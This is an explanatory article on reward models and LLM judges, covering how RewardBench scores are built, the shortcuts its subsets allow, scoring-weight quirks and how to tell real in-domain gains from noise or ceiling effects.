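# Out-of-distribution generalisation of LLM judges and reward models: why in-domain gains may not show on RewardBench

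## Reward models, LLM judges and what counts as out of distribution

Developers of language models need to compare far more answers than people have time to read, so they use other models for much of the comparison. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for a better answer. An LLM judge is a language model that takes a prompt with one or more answers and writes which answer is better or what grade an answer deserves. Developers use both to supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, pick the best of several sampled answers, and rank finished systems.

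Many teams tune an evaluator on examples of the judgments they care about, then test it on held-out examples from the same source (an in-domain test) and usually on a public benchmark as well. A common choice is RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*), which combines 23 small datasets covering chat, safety, code and mathematics. An evaluator's results on the two tests often differ.

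### One pair, three evaluators

Nearly all work in this field uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse). Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" The chosen answer is "No, 91 is 7 times 13." The rejected answer is "Yes. It is odd, it does not end in 5, and its digits add up to 10, so 3 does not divide it either." Everything in the rejected answer is true except the "yes". It is also longer and shows more working, so an evaluator that has only learned to prefer long, reasoned answers will get this pair wrong.

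A reward model handles the two answers separately. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that would normally predict the next word, has given way to a layer that outputs one number. Suppose it gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

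$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. A score of 2.0 therefore means little by itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of training never requires the scores to have a meaningful absolute scale.

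Training adjusts the model to make the human labels as probable as possible. For each pair it reduces the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss in the example is 0.31. It would be 1.31 if the scores were swapped. If the gap in the right direction grows from 1 to 4, the loss drops to 0.02, although the ranking was already correct. A falling loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean more correct rankings. The label also doesn't specify how wide the gap should be. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength, which the model has to infer from other comparisons.

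Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate scoring model. It trains the chat model itself on preference pairs, and the result doubles as an evaluator, because one can read an implicit reward off its probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The numerator π is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the reference model that training started from, and β is a constant. The term Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The answer with the higher ratio of new probability to old therefore gets the higher reward. Suppose the chosen answer has gone from a probability of 0.0005 to 0.002 and the rejected one from 0.005 to 0.010. The ratios are 4 and 2, so the chosen answer scores higher, even though the model is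 still five times as likely to write the rejected one. The method needs both sets of probabilities, which is why Lambert and colleagues could score DPO models only where the reference model was available.

An LLM judge usually receives the prompt and both answers together. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) write this as a mapping from a question and two responses, (Q, R₁, R₂), to an optional written explanation and a verdict, (C, V). They instructed the judge to base its decision on logical soundness and correctness, ignore style and length, and output "A" or "B". For the pair above, a good judge would multiply 7 by 13 in its explanation and then choose the first answer.

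### Tuning a judge

A capable language model can judge without special training, but teams tune smaller ones because a specialised judge can match a larger general one at lower cost. The usual methods all start from pairs of answers with a known correct verdict. Singh and colleagues got theirs from mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers. They paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that the judge could not pick the right one from differences in style between models.

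In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stronger teacher model, here GPT-4o, writes several judgments of each pair. The researchers keep those that reach the correct verdict and train the judge to imitate them. DPO also uses the incorrect judgments, pairing each as the rejected text with a correct judgment as the chosen text. The term "DPO evaluator" can therefore mean either a judge trained on pairs of judgments or a chat model trained with the same algorithm on pairs of answers, from which one reads an implicit reward. Readers may need to check which one a paper means.

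Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, the judge produces several judgments of the same pair, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If six of eight are correct, the average is 0.75, and training discourages each wrong judgment three times as strongly as it encourages each correct one. If all eight are correct, none scores above the average, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Some teams combine methods, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where the reasoning judges first imitated a teacher and then trained with GRPO.

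### Counting correct verdicts

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the evaluator ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. A reward model is correct on a pair if it gives the chosen answer a higher score, by any margin.

Judges bring a complication, because the order in which the answers appear can sway the verdict. *JudgePanel* (2026), a paper on training a compact judge, found this position bias in most of the judge-specialised models it compared. One remedy is to run every pair twice with the answers swapped. Consistent accuracy, the measure that Singh and colleagues use, then counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right:

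$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[V(x) = V^*(x) \ \text{and}\ V(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

P is the set of test pairs, x̄ is the same pair in the opposite order, V is the judge's verdict and V* is the correct one. Others average accuracy over the two orders, as *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) does for judgments of websites. If a judge gets 60 of 100 pairs right in both orders, 30 right in only one order and 10 wrong in both, its averaged accuracy is 75%, while its consistent accuracy, which counts only pairs it gets right in both orders, is 60%.

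Consistent accuracy also has a different baseline. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. On one of the mathematics tests by Singh and colleagues, an untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored about 31%, which is slightly better than guessing, though it looks worse if the reader assumes a 50% baseline. A reward model that scores each answer separately is unaffected by their order, so its score is the same on both measures. An in-domain result and a benchmark result are directly comparable only if both count correct verdicts in the same way.

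### Four ways the test can differ from the training data

"Out of distribution" describes a relation between a test and a particular training set. The same benchmark can be foreign to one evaluator and familiar to another. Singh and colleagues make the relation more precise by splitting the judge's input into parts:

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

Q is the distribution of questions, including their subjects and levels of difficulty. R is the distribution of responses, including the style, quality and quirks of the models that wrote them. R appears twice because the judge compares two responses. Either distribution can change while the other stays fixed, and the experiments described later make use of this.

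A test can be out of distribution because its questions are new. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests evaluators on legal tasks, mostly Chinese ones, and reports that existing fine-tuned reward models transfer to them less reliably than strong general-purpose language models do. An evaluator that is good at spotting weak answers to everyday questions may not know enough law to judge legal ones.

Reward models can struggle with answers from new models even when the questions stay the same. Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write at greater length, so Llama's answers are out of distribution for a reward model trained on Qwen's. They also cite an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after the researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones.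 Translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy by only about two points. The experiment shows that the reward model was sensitive to changes in the answers, but inserting random words is much cruder than switching models, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall in practice.

The product of Q and R describes the material that the judge receives, but not the form of the task, which can also change. For example, a judge that learnt to grade single answers may have to choose between two. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges of images and text on safety comparisons in a pairwise format absent from training. The untuned model scored 73.07%, the version tuned by SFT 49.40%, and a version tuned by reinforcement learning 82.23%. The examples were also new, so the format may not explain the SFT judge's whole drop.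 But on the same benchmark's other task, matching images to text, the SFT judge scored less than four points below the untuned model, so new examples alone did not always cause a large drop.

The last change is in what "better" means. Lambert and colleagues describe the reward model UltraRM-13b as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. It ranked the refusal first on only 18% of RewardBench's pairs about dangerous requests, but scored 94.8% on harmless prompts that merely contain alarming words, where the right choice is to answer. An evaluator that could not tell the two answers apart would score near 50%, so the 18% result means that UltraRM's scores separated the two answers quite well but ranked them by a different standard.

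In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge's choice of criteria from how rigorously it applies them. In mathematics the criterion is rarely in doubt, so the verdict depends on rigour. In open-ended chat, a judge can apply a criterion carefully and still be wrong because it chose the wrong one. More training on the old criteria would not obviously help in that case, and might hurt.

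Real tests usually change several things at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as other datasets about harmlessness. The paper acknowledges that the prompts, the style of the answers, the annotation procedure and the annotators' standards may all differ at once, and that its results cannot show which of these differences hurt performance. Moving from a team's own data to RewardBench usually combines differences in the same way.

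### The puzzle

In one experiment by Le and colleagues, a reward model's advantage shrank outside the dataset it was trained on. They trained a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's harmlessness data, using labels from a smaller reward model. The larger model's advantage over the smaller one was 3.09 percentage points on held-out pairs from that dataset, 1.97 points on a second harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and zero on a third, RAIL.

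The same thing can happen with RewardBench. A team tunes an evaluator, gains several points on its own held-out data, and finds almost no change on the benchmark. There are at least four possible explanations:

- There was no room to improve. If the untuned evaluator already gets 98 pairs in 100 right, tuning can add two points at most.
- The difference is noise. With a limited number of test pairs, a small real gain can vanish, or a small apparent one can arise, through the luck of which pairs the test contains.
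- The comparison is unfair. The baseline may have trained on prompts or answers that also appear in the benchmark, or the two scores may rest on different instructions or different definitions of accuracy.
- The gain failed to transfer. Tuning taught the evaluator something that holds for the training source and does not hold elsewhere.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same result, and the score alone does not show which ones do. They also need different fixes: a harder test, a larger test, a rerun under equal conditions, or a change to the training.

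## How a RewardBench score is put together

The RewardBench total is an average of averages, so one more correct verdict can raise it five times as much in one part of the benchmark as in another. Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts and answers from existing evaluations, whereas the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses unseen prompts. The label for most pairs follows from how the team built them. For instance, one answer may come from a much stronger model or contain a known bug. People then checked the pairs by hand, which left 2,985 of the initial 5,123.

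The last column of the table gives the mean length, in characters, of the chosen and rejected texts, including the prompt. The figures come from the leaderboard's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The page has no figures for PRM Math.

| Subset | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | **358** | | | |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B | 2,283 / 646 |
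| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B | 2,001 / 2,127 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | text-davinci-003 | 1,590 / 526 |
| MT Bench Easy | 28 | Graded 10 by GPT-4 | Graded 1 | 1,563 / 2,129 |
| MT Bench Medium | 40 | Graded 9 | Graded 2 to 5 | 1,558 / 1,733 |
| **Chat Hard** | **456** | | | |
| MT Bench Hard | 37 | Graded 7 or 8 | Graded 5 or 6 | 1,225 / 1,471 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better answer from older preference data | Worse answer from the same data | 553 / 530 |
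| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | Weak model's answer to the prompt | Stronger answer to a similar prompt | 287 / 712 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | Answer that follows the prompt | ChatGPT's answer to GPT-4's variant of the prompt | 735 / 1,623 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Answer that follows the prompt | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answer | 378 / 359 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | Answer that follows the prompt | Hand-made misleading answer | 666 / 1,139 |
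| **Safety** | **740** | | | |
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | GPT-3.5's refusal | Harmful answer from an uncensored model | 597 / 1,828 |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | GPT-3.5's refusal | Offensive answer from an uncensored model | 365 / 1,092 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | Answer that complies | 584 / 904 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Answer that complies | Full or partial refusal | 771 / 466 |
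| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | 755 / 1,389 |
| **Reasoning** | **1,431** | | | |
| PRM Math | 447 | Human reference solution | Wrong solution from a GPT-4 variant | – |
| HumanEvalPack C++ | 164 | Correct program | Program with a bug | 709 / 705 |
| HumanEvalPack Go | 164 | Correct program | Program with a bug | 738 / 734 |
| HumanEvalPack Java | 164 | Correct program | Program with a bug | 821 / 814 |
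| HumanEvalPack JavaScript | 164 | Correct program | Program with a bug | 677 / 673 |
| HumanEvalPack Python | 164 | Correct program | Program with a bug | 618 / 616 |
| HumanEvalPack Rust | 164 | Correct program | Program with a bug | 666 / 660 |

### Chat and Chat Hard

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. GPT-4 Turbo wins 97.7% of the time and Alpaca 7B only 26.5%, so the AlpacaEval Easy pairs match a very strong chatbot against a very weak one. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are also much longer. An evaluator that always picked the longer answer would probably do well on these pairs and on AlpacaEval Hard, where the chosen answers are three times as long as the rejected ones.

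Lambert and colleagues write that they designed RewardBench so that chosen answers are about as long as rejected ones, or shorter. But according to the leaderboard's own length figures, chosen answers are longer in AlpacaEval Easy, AlpacaEval Hard and XSTest Should Respond, which together hold 445 pairs. AlpacaEval Length does remove length as a cue, because the two models that wrote its answers have similar average answer lengths. More than ten reward models still reached 90% on it.

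The MT Bench subsets reuse grades from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave to chatbot answers. In the Easy pairs, the rejected text is longer than the chosen text (551 tokens against 377) but has fewer distinct tokens (116 against 166). The lowest grades often went to gibberish or repetitive text, so an evaluator can solve many of these pairs by noticing repetition. The Hard pairs differ mostly in style, such as in length, and the team accepted either answer as the better one if there was a reason for it.

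The rest of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* to test whether LLM judges can pick the answer that does what the prompt asked. For the Natural subset, they sampled pairs from older preference datasets, then corrected or discarded those with no objectively better answer. The other four subsets are adversarial: the wrong answer is meant to look better than the right one.

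To make a Neighbor pair, Zeng and colleagues take a prompt and search the same dataset for the most similar prompt below a similarity threshold, which keeps the two tasks different. The chosen answer is a response to the original prompt from a weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The rejected answer is the dataset's reference answer to the similar prompt, written by a stronger model or a person. If the original prompt asks for cleaning uses of vinegar, the rejected answer might be an excellent list of cooking uses. For GPTInst, GPT-4 writes the similar prompt and ChatGPT answers it. For GPTOut, GPT-4 writes a plausible but unhelpful answer to the original prompt. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may give judges based on GPT-4 an unfair advantage.

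A filter then makes the adversarial subsets harder. Four judges based on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the filter removes the pair if most of them are correct. The researchers check and edit the remaining pairs. Vague labels don't explain the difficulty, since experts agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar pairs, against 66% for human annotators in AlpacaFarm, one of the older datasets. The difficulty comes partly from ChatGPT's particular weaknesses, because the filter discards pairs that ChatGPT tends to judge correctly. This makes it much less surprising that a later version of GPT-3.5 scored 14.9% on Neighbor in the RewardBench paper.

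Evaluators that favour polished or long answers tend to score below 50% on these adversarial pairs. Starling-RM-34B, a large reward model, got 91.0% on Natural and 31.3% on Neighbor. But preferring the shorter answer can also be a shortcut, because the chosen text in Neighbor, GPTInst and Manual is much shorter on average. If tuning makes an evaluator penalise long answers, the evaluator could gain on Chat Hard without getting any better at checking whether an answer follows the prompt, and it might lose on AlpacaEval. More generally, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues suspect in *reWordBench* that overfitting accounts for part of the recent gains on standard benchmarks.

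The judge's prompt also affects its score. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 averaged 73.1% over the four adversarial subsets. It reached 80.8% when Zeng and colleagues added a few explicit rules, such as prioritising whether the answer honestly carries out the instruction. A tuned judge with a careful prompt can therefore beat an untuned one with a plain prompt even if the tuning had no effect.

### Safety

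Four of the Safety subsets reward caution. In the two Refusals subsets, the chosen answer is always a refusal by GPT-3.5, and the rejected one comes from Dolphin, a version of Mistral 7B without the usual safety training. An evaluator can get every pair right by recognising the wording of a refusal, without reading the prompt. XSTest Should Refuse mostly works the same way. Its source had 200 suitable prompts, but the subset includes only 154, because none of the models complied with the other 46 and the team could not reasonably get people to write the harmful text.

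In XSTest Should Respond, the refusal is the rejected response, because the prompts only sound alarming, like a question about how to kill a computer process. Where no model had refused, the team inserted a stock apology as the rejected response. An evaluator that always prefers refusals would do well on the Refusals subsets but get these 250 pairs wrong, so it has to take the prompt into account to do well on both.

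In the Do Not Answer subset, the chosen text can be any harmless answer, not only an outright refusal. That may explain why ArmoRM, the highest-scoring reward model in the paper, got 79.4% there but at least 93% on the other subsets that reward caution.

### Code and mathematics

HumanEvalPack has 164 programming problems, each in six languages, with a correct and a buggy program for each problem in each language. The two programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so tone, formatting and general fluency don't help an evaluator tell them apart. The correct program is longer on average in all six languages, but only by two to seven characters. An evaluator might still pick the correct program by noticing that a token in the other looks unusual, without working out what either program does.

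PRM Math is much more open to shortcuts. Its problems come from MATH, a set of competition questions. The chosen answer is the human reference solution, and the rejected answer is a faulty solution that a fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote for PRM800K, a dataset of model solutions with a label on each step. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) object in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that the two kinds of solution look different. People skip steps, so the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps than the faulty ones. An evaluator that prefers terse, textbook-like mathematics can therefore score highly without finding any errors.

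Results in the RewardBench paper fit this objection. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, scored 95.1% on PRM Math, while GPT-4o scored 72.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 67.3%. On code, the small model scored between 49% and 68%, depending on the language, while both GPT-4 models scored above 93% in every language. The small model is unlikely to be the better judge of mathematics. Another reward model, Beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, scored 8.7% on PRM Math, far below chance, so it seems to strongly prefer the machine-written solutions.

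Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove the difference. It has 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones from various models. According to *AceMath* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote the human solution to produce the correct one, so all ten are machine-written. An evaluator passes a problem only if it ranks the correct solution above all nine others. *AceMath* also reports that most reward models score about 30% or less on this test, and says that scores above 95% on RewardBench may be partly due to the human solutions being short.

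The stricter rule accounts for some of that drop. Guessing passes 10% of problems, and an evaluator that independently won each comparison 90% of the time would pass only 0.9⁹, or 39%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) draws one of the nine incorrect solutions at random, so guessing again scores 50%. The change in ranking is better evidence against PRM Math than the low scores. On the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, the small Pythia model falls below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between scores on PRM Math and how well policies optimised with the same reward models performed.

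Their remaining complaint is that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are reportedly wrong. That figure covers the whole dataset, and the share of the 447 pairs with a wrong label could be much smaller. If a fifth of the rejected solutions were correct, an evaluator that judged correctness perfectly and guessed on those pairs would score about 90%. ArmoRM scored 98.7%, so either few pairs have this problem or ArmoRM was using something other than correctness to choose.

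### From 23 subsets to one number

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally, so larger subsets have more influence. Reasoning has 984 code pairs but only 447 mathematics pairs, so the leaderboard's source code on Hugging Face weights the mathematics subset, PRM Math, as though it also had 984. The Reasoning score is therefore the average of code accuracy and mathematics accuracy, and half of it comes from PRM Math, a disputed subset. GPT-4 Turbo, which was weak on PRM Math, gets 82.7 under this rule and would get about 88.5 if every pair counted equally.

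The original total also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, made up of about 17,200 pairs from four older test sets: Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic HHH, Stanford Human Preferences and OpenAI's summarisation data. These four count equally despite their very different sizes. Prior Sets as a whole has half the weight of the other sections. Lambert and colleagues cite noise and poorly defined tasks as reasons, and the leaderboard page on Hugging Face adds that developers could raise their scores by training on the matching public training sets. The total is

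$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

For ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, the published section scores give

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = \frac{400.35}{4.5} = 89.0$$

Later papers often leave out Prior Sets and report the plain mean of the four main sections. This raises ArmoRM's score from the published 89.0 to 90.8, with the same verdicts. A team that compared its own four-section mean with the published score could mistake the change of formula for progress.

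The RewardBench paper ranks the two kinds of total together, using the four-section mean for models without Prior Sets results. Prometheus-8x7B-v2.0, an LLM judge, scores 75.3, just above Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 74.7. But Mixtral's total includes 50.3 on Prior Sets, and its four-section mean is 77.8. In *Separate Scores*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, ArmoRM's developer Haoxiang-Wang objected that the mixed ranking favours models without Prior Sets results and asked for a separate column with the four-section mean. The safest way to compare totals from different papers or leaderboard versions is to recompute them from the four section scores.

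### What one pair is worth

In the four-section mean, each section contributes up to 25 points, so one Chat pair is worth 25/358, or 0.070 points. Code counts for half of the Reasoning score, so one code pair is worth 12.5/984, or 0.013 points.

| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Points per pair | Points for 20 more correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 0.070 | 1.40 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 0.055 | 1.10 |
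| Safety | 740 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| PRM Math | 447 | 0.028 | 0.56 |
| Code | 984 | 0.013 | 0.25 |

In the original formula, with Prior Sets, each pair is worth a ninth less.

These weights can hide a real improvement. Suppose a team tunes an evaluator on code reviews, and it then gets 55 more code pairs right but 10 more Chat pairs wrong. The code pairs add 0.70 points to the total and the Chat pairs subtract 0.70, so the total doesn't change, although the evaluator gives 45 more correct verdicts than before. The section scores would show both changes, with Reasoning up 2.8 points and Chat down 2.8.

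### Opposite profiles behind one Safety score

A section score can also hide gains on one subset that are offset by losses on another. An evaluator that always preferred the more cautious answer would get 490 of the 740 Safety pairs right (66%), while one that always preferred the compliant answer would get the other 250 right (34%). Real evaluators are less extreme, but the differences between them on individual subsets can cancel out almost exactly in the section score. The table compares two models that Lambert and colleagues tested as DPO reward models, with the Safety score recomputed from the subset results.

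| | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Matter-0.1-7B-boost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 93.0 | 63.0 |
| Refusals Offensive | 83.0 | 53.0 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 80.5 | 57.8 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 41.6 | 96.8 |
| Do Not Answer | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Safety, recomputed | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Safety, as published | 76.3 | 66.3 |

Qwen rates a refusal higher than an answer for most harmless questions that sound alarming. Matter almost never makes that mistake, but it rates the harmful answer higher in more than a third of the Refusals Dangerous pairs. Chatbots trained with the two evaluators would probably behave very differently. Yet if tuning moved an evaluator from one profile to the other, its Safety score would barely change.

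The published scores are ten points apart because of a mistake in the leaderboard's code. An earlier version on Hugging Face gives XSTest Should Refuse 250 pairs and Should Respond 154, the reverse of the true counts. The developers corrected this on 9 September 2024, according to a comment in the later code. The mistake raised the scores of cautious evaluators. One that always chose the cautious answer would have received 79% on Safety instead of 66%. With the right counts, ArmoRM's Safety score falls from 92.2 to 90.5, which lowers its total from 89.0 to 88.6 and its four-section mean from 90.8 to 90.4. Anyone comparing a new result with the Safety scores in the 2024 paper should first recompute the old ones from the five subsets.

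## Working out how much improvement RewardBench can still show

The best evaluator in the 2024 RewardBench paper, ArmoRM, has a corrected four-section mean of 90.4, so it got about one verdict in ten wrong. By late 2024 the top score had risen to about 95, with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then reported 97.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an experimental reward model with 8 billion parameters that got about one verdict in 45 wrong.

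Some newer papers report lower totals. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6 for its new reward model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports 91.7 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model used as a judge without tuning. That score may cover only part of the benchmark. If it covers the whole benchmark, a team that starts from a current model is already above the best score in the 2024 paper.

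The top models on RewardBench are also less varied than they appear on the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

### Where the room is

Chat had almost no room for improvement from the start. In the 2024 paper, the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 99.4% on Chat (two errors in 358 pairs) but only 65.1% on Chat Hard. ArmoRM scored 96.9% and 76.8%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a later model with a total of 93.1, scored lower than ArmoRM on Chat (94.7%) but much higher on Chat Hard (88.4%). Its lead on Chat Hard adds 2.9 points to its total, more than the difference between the two models' totals.

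Tuning a judge can produce the same pattern. In *S2J* (2025), tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its score from 97.5% to 97.8% on Chat and from 58.3% to 74.1% on Chat Hard, so the Chat score alone would miss most of the improvement.

The code pairs also leave little room for improvement, at least for strong judges. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that a GPT-4o judge could get at most five more of the 164 pairs right in each programming language, and fewer than 45 more of the 447 mathematics pairs.

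### Points and errors

Near a ceiling, the number of points gained depends heavily on where the evaluator started. Error reduction, the share of the old errors that has gone, makes gains from different starting points easier to compare:

$$\text{Error reduction} = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}{100 - A_{\text{old}}}$$

A is accuracy in per cent. Suppose tuning raises a judge's accuracy on its in-domain test from 70% to 76%. Its errors fall from 30 to 24 per 100 pairs, a 20% reduction. The table shows what happens if its errors also fall by 20% in every section of RewardBench. The error counts for Reasoning assume the judge is equally accurate on code and mathematics.

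| Section | Before | After | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.0 | 97.6 | 11 | 9 |
| Chat Hard | 77.0 | 81.6 | 105 | 84 |
| Safety | 92.0 | 93.6 | 59 | 47 |
| Reasoning | 97.0 | 97.6 | 43 | 34 |
| Mean | 90.75 | 92.60 | | |

The judge gains 6 points in domain but 1.85 on RewardBench, even though the improvement transferred in full. To gain 6 points on RewardBench, it would have to remove 65% of its errors there.

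The total rises even less if only some sections improve, and the amount depends on which ones. It rises by 0.3 points if only Chat and Reasoning improve, a gain that comes from about eleven pairs, and by 1.15 points if only Chat Hard improves.

A team learns very little if its Chat score stays flat, because complete transfer would have changed only two verdicts. Lack of room can't explain a flat Chat Hard score, which had room to rise by more than 4.6 points.

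Progress among the top scores also hasn't slowed when measured by error reduction. The step from ArmoRM to INF-ORM removed 49% of the remaining errors and the step from INF-ORM to the 97.8 model removed 55%, even though the total score rose by 4.7 points in the first step and only 2.7 in the second.

Error reduction becomes erratic when few errors are left. If FsfairX corrected one of its two Chat errors, its error reduction would be 50%, based on a single pair. It is best to give the number of errors next to the percentage.

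### The luck of the test pairs

Another set of 358 chat pairs, built in the same way, would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p (as a fraction) on n independent pairs it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the untuned judge in the example, this gives 0.9 points for Chat, 2.0 for Chat Hard and 1.0 for Safety. Reasoning comes to 0.5, after allowing for the equal weight of code and mathematics. The standard error of the total is

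$$SE_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{0.9^2 + 2.0^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.6$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so a total of 90.75 could easily be 1.2 points higher or lower on another sample of pairs. Chat Hard, the section with the most room for improvement, contributes about two thirds of the variance.

The formula slightly understates the standard error for code, because each problem appears in six languages and a judge that misunderstands a problem may fail it in several of them. But even if the six verdicts on each problem always agreed, the standard error of the total would barely change.

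Published gains can be smaller than this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports a score of 93.6, which is 0.5 points higher than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of about one standard error. The new model judges roughly two more pairs correctly on Chat, six more on Chat Hard and one fewer on Safety, with a small gain on Reasoning.

Standard errors also give "saturated" a more precise meaning. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the standard error of that gap:

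$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Among the 20 leading open models in the 2024 paper, the five best Chat scores range from 99.4% to 97.8%. This gives an index of 0.84, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. The five best totals in the main table of Liu and colleagues range from 97.8 to 94.3, which gives an index of about 0.4, or moderate saturation.

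The index uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because of their size. This choice is debatable, and it makes the noise look much larger. With the actual number of pairs, the index for the total would be practically zero, but the 1.6-point gap between the Chat scores would still be within its 95% margin of 1.7 points. The case for calling Chat saturated is therefore fairly solid, while the total could still separate the best models of 2025.

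### Comparing two evaluators on the same pairs

The standard error of a single score is a poor guide to whether one evaluator beats another, because both have judged the same pairs. Most pairs are easy for both evaluators or hard for both, and these pairs carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test leaves them out. If tuning fixes b pairs that the judge used to get wrong and breaks c pairs that it used to get right, the test statistic is

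$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would come up less than 5% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

Suppose tuning fixes 15 Chat Hard pairs and breaks 5. The statistic is 100/20 = 5.0 (p ≈ 0.025), and the net gain is ten pairs, or 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.1. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference, and the gain would look like noise. If tuning fixes 10 pairs and breaks 6, the statistic is 16/16 = 1.0, which is no evidence of improvement, but the interval from −0.8 to 2.6 points doesn't rule out a useful gain.

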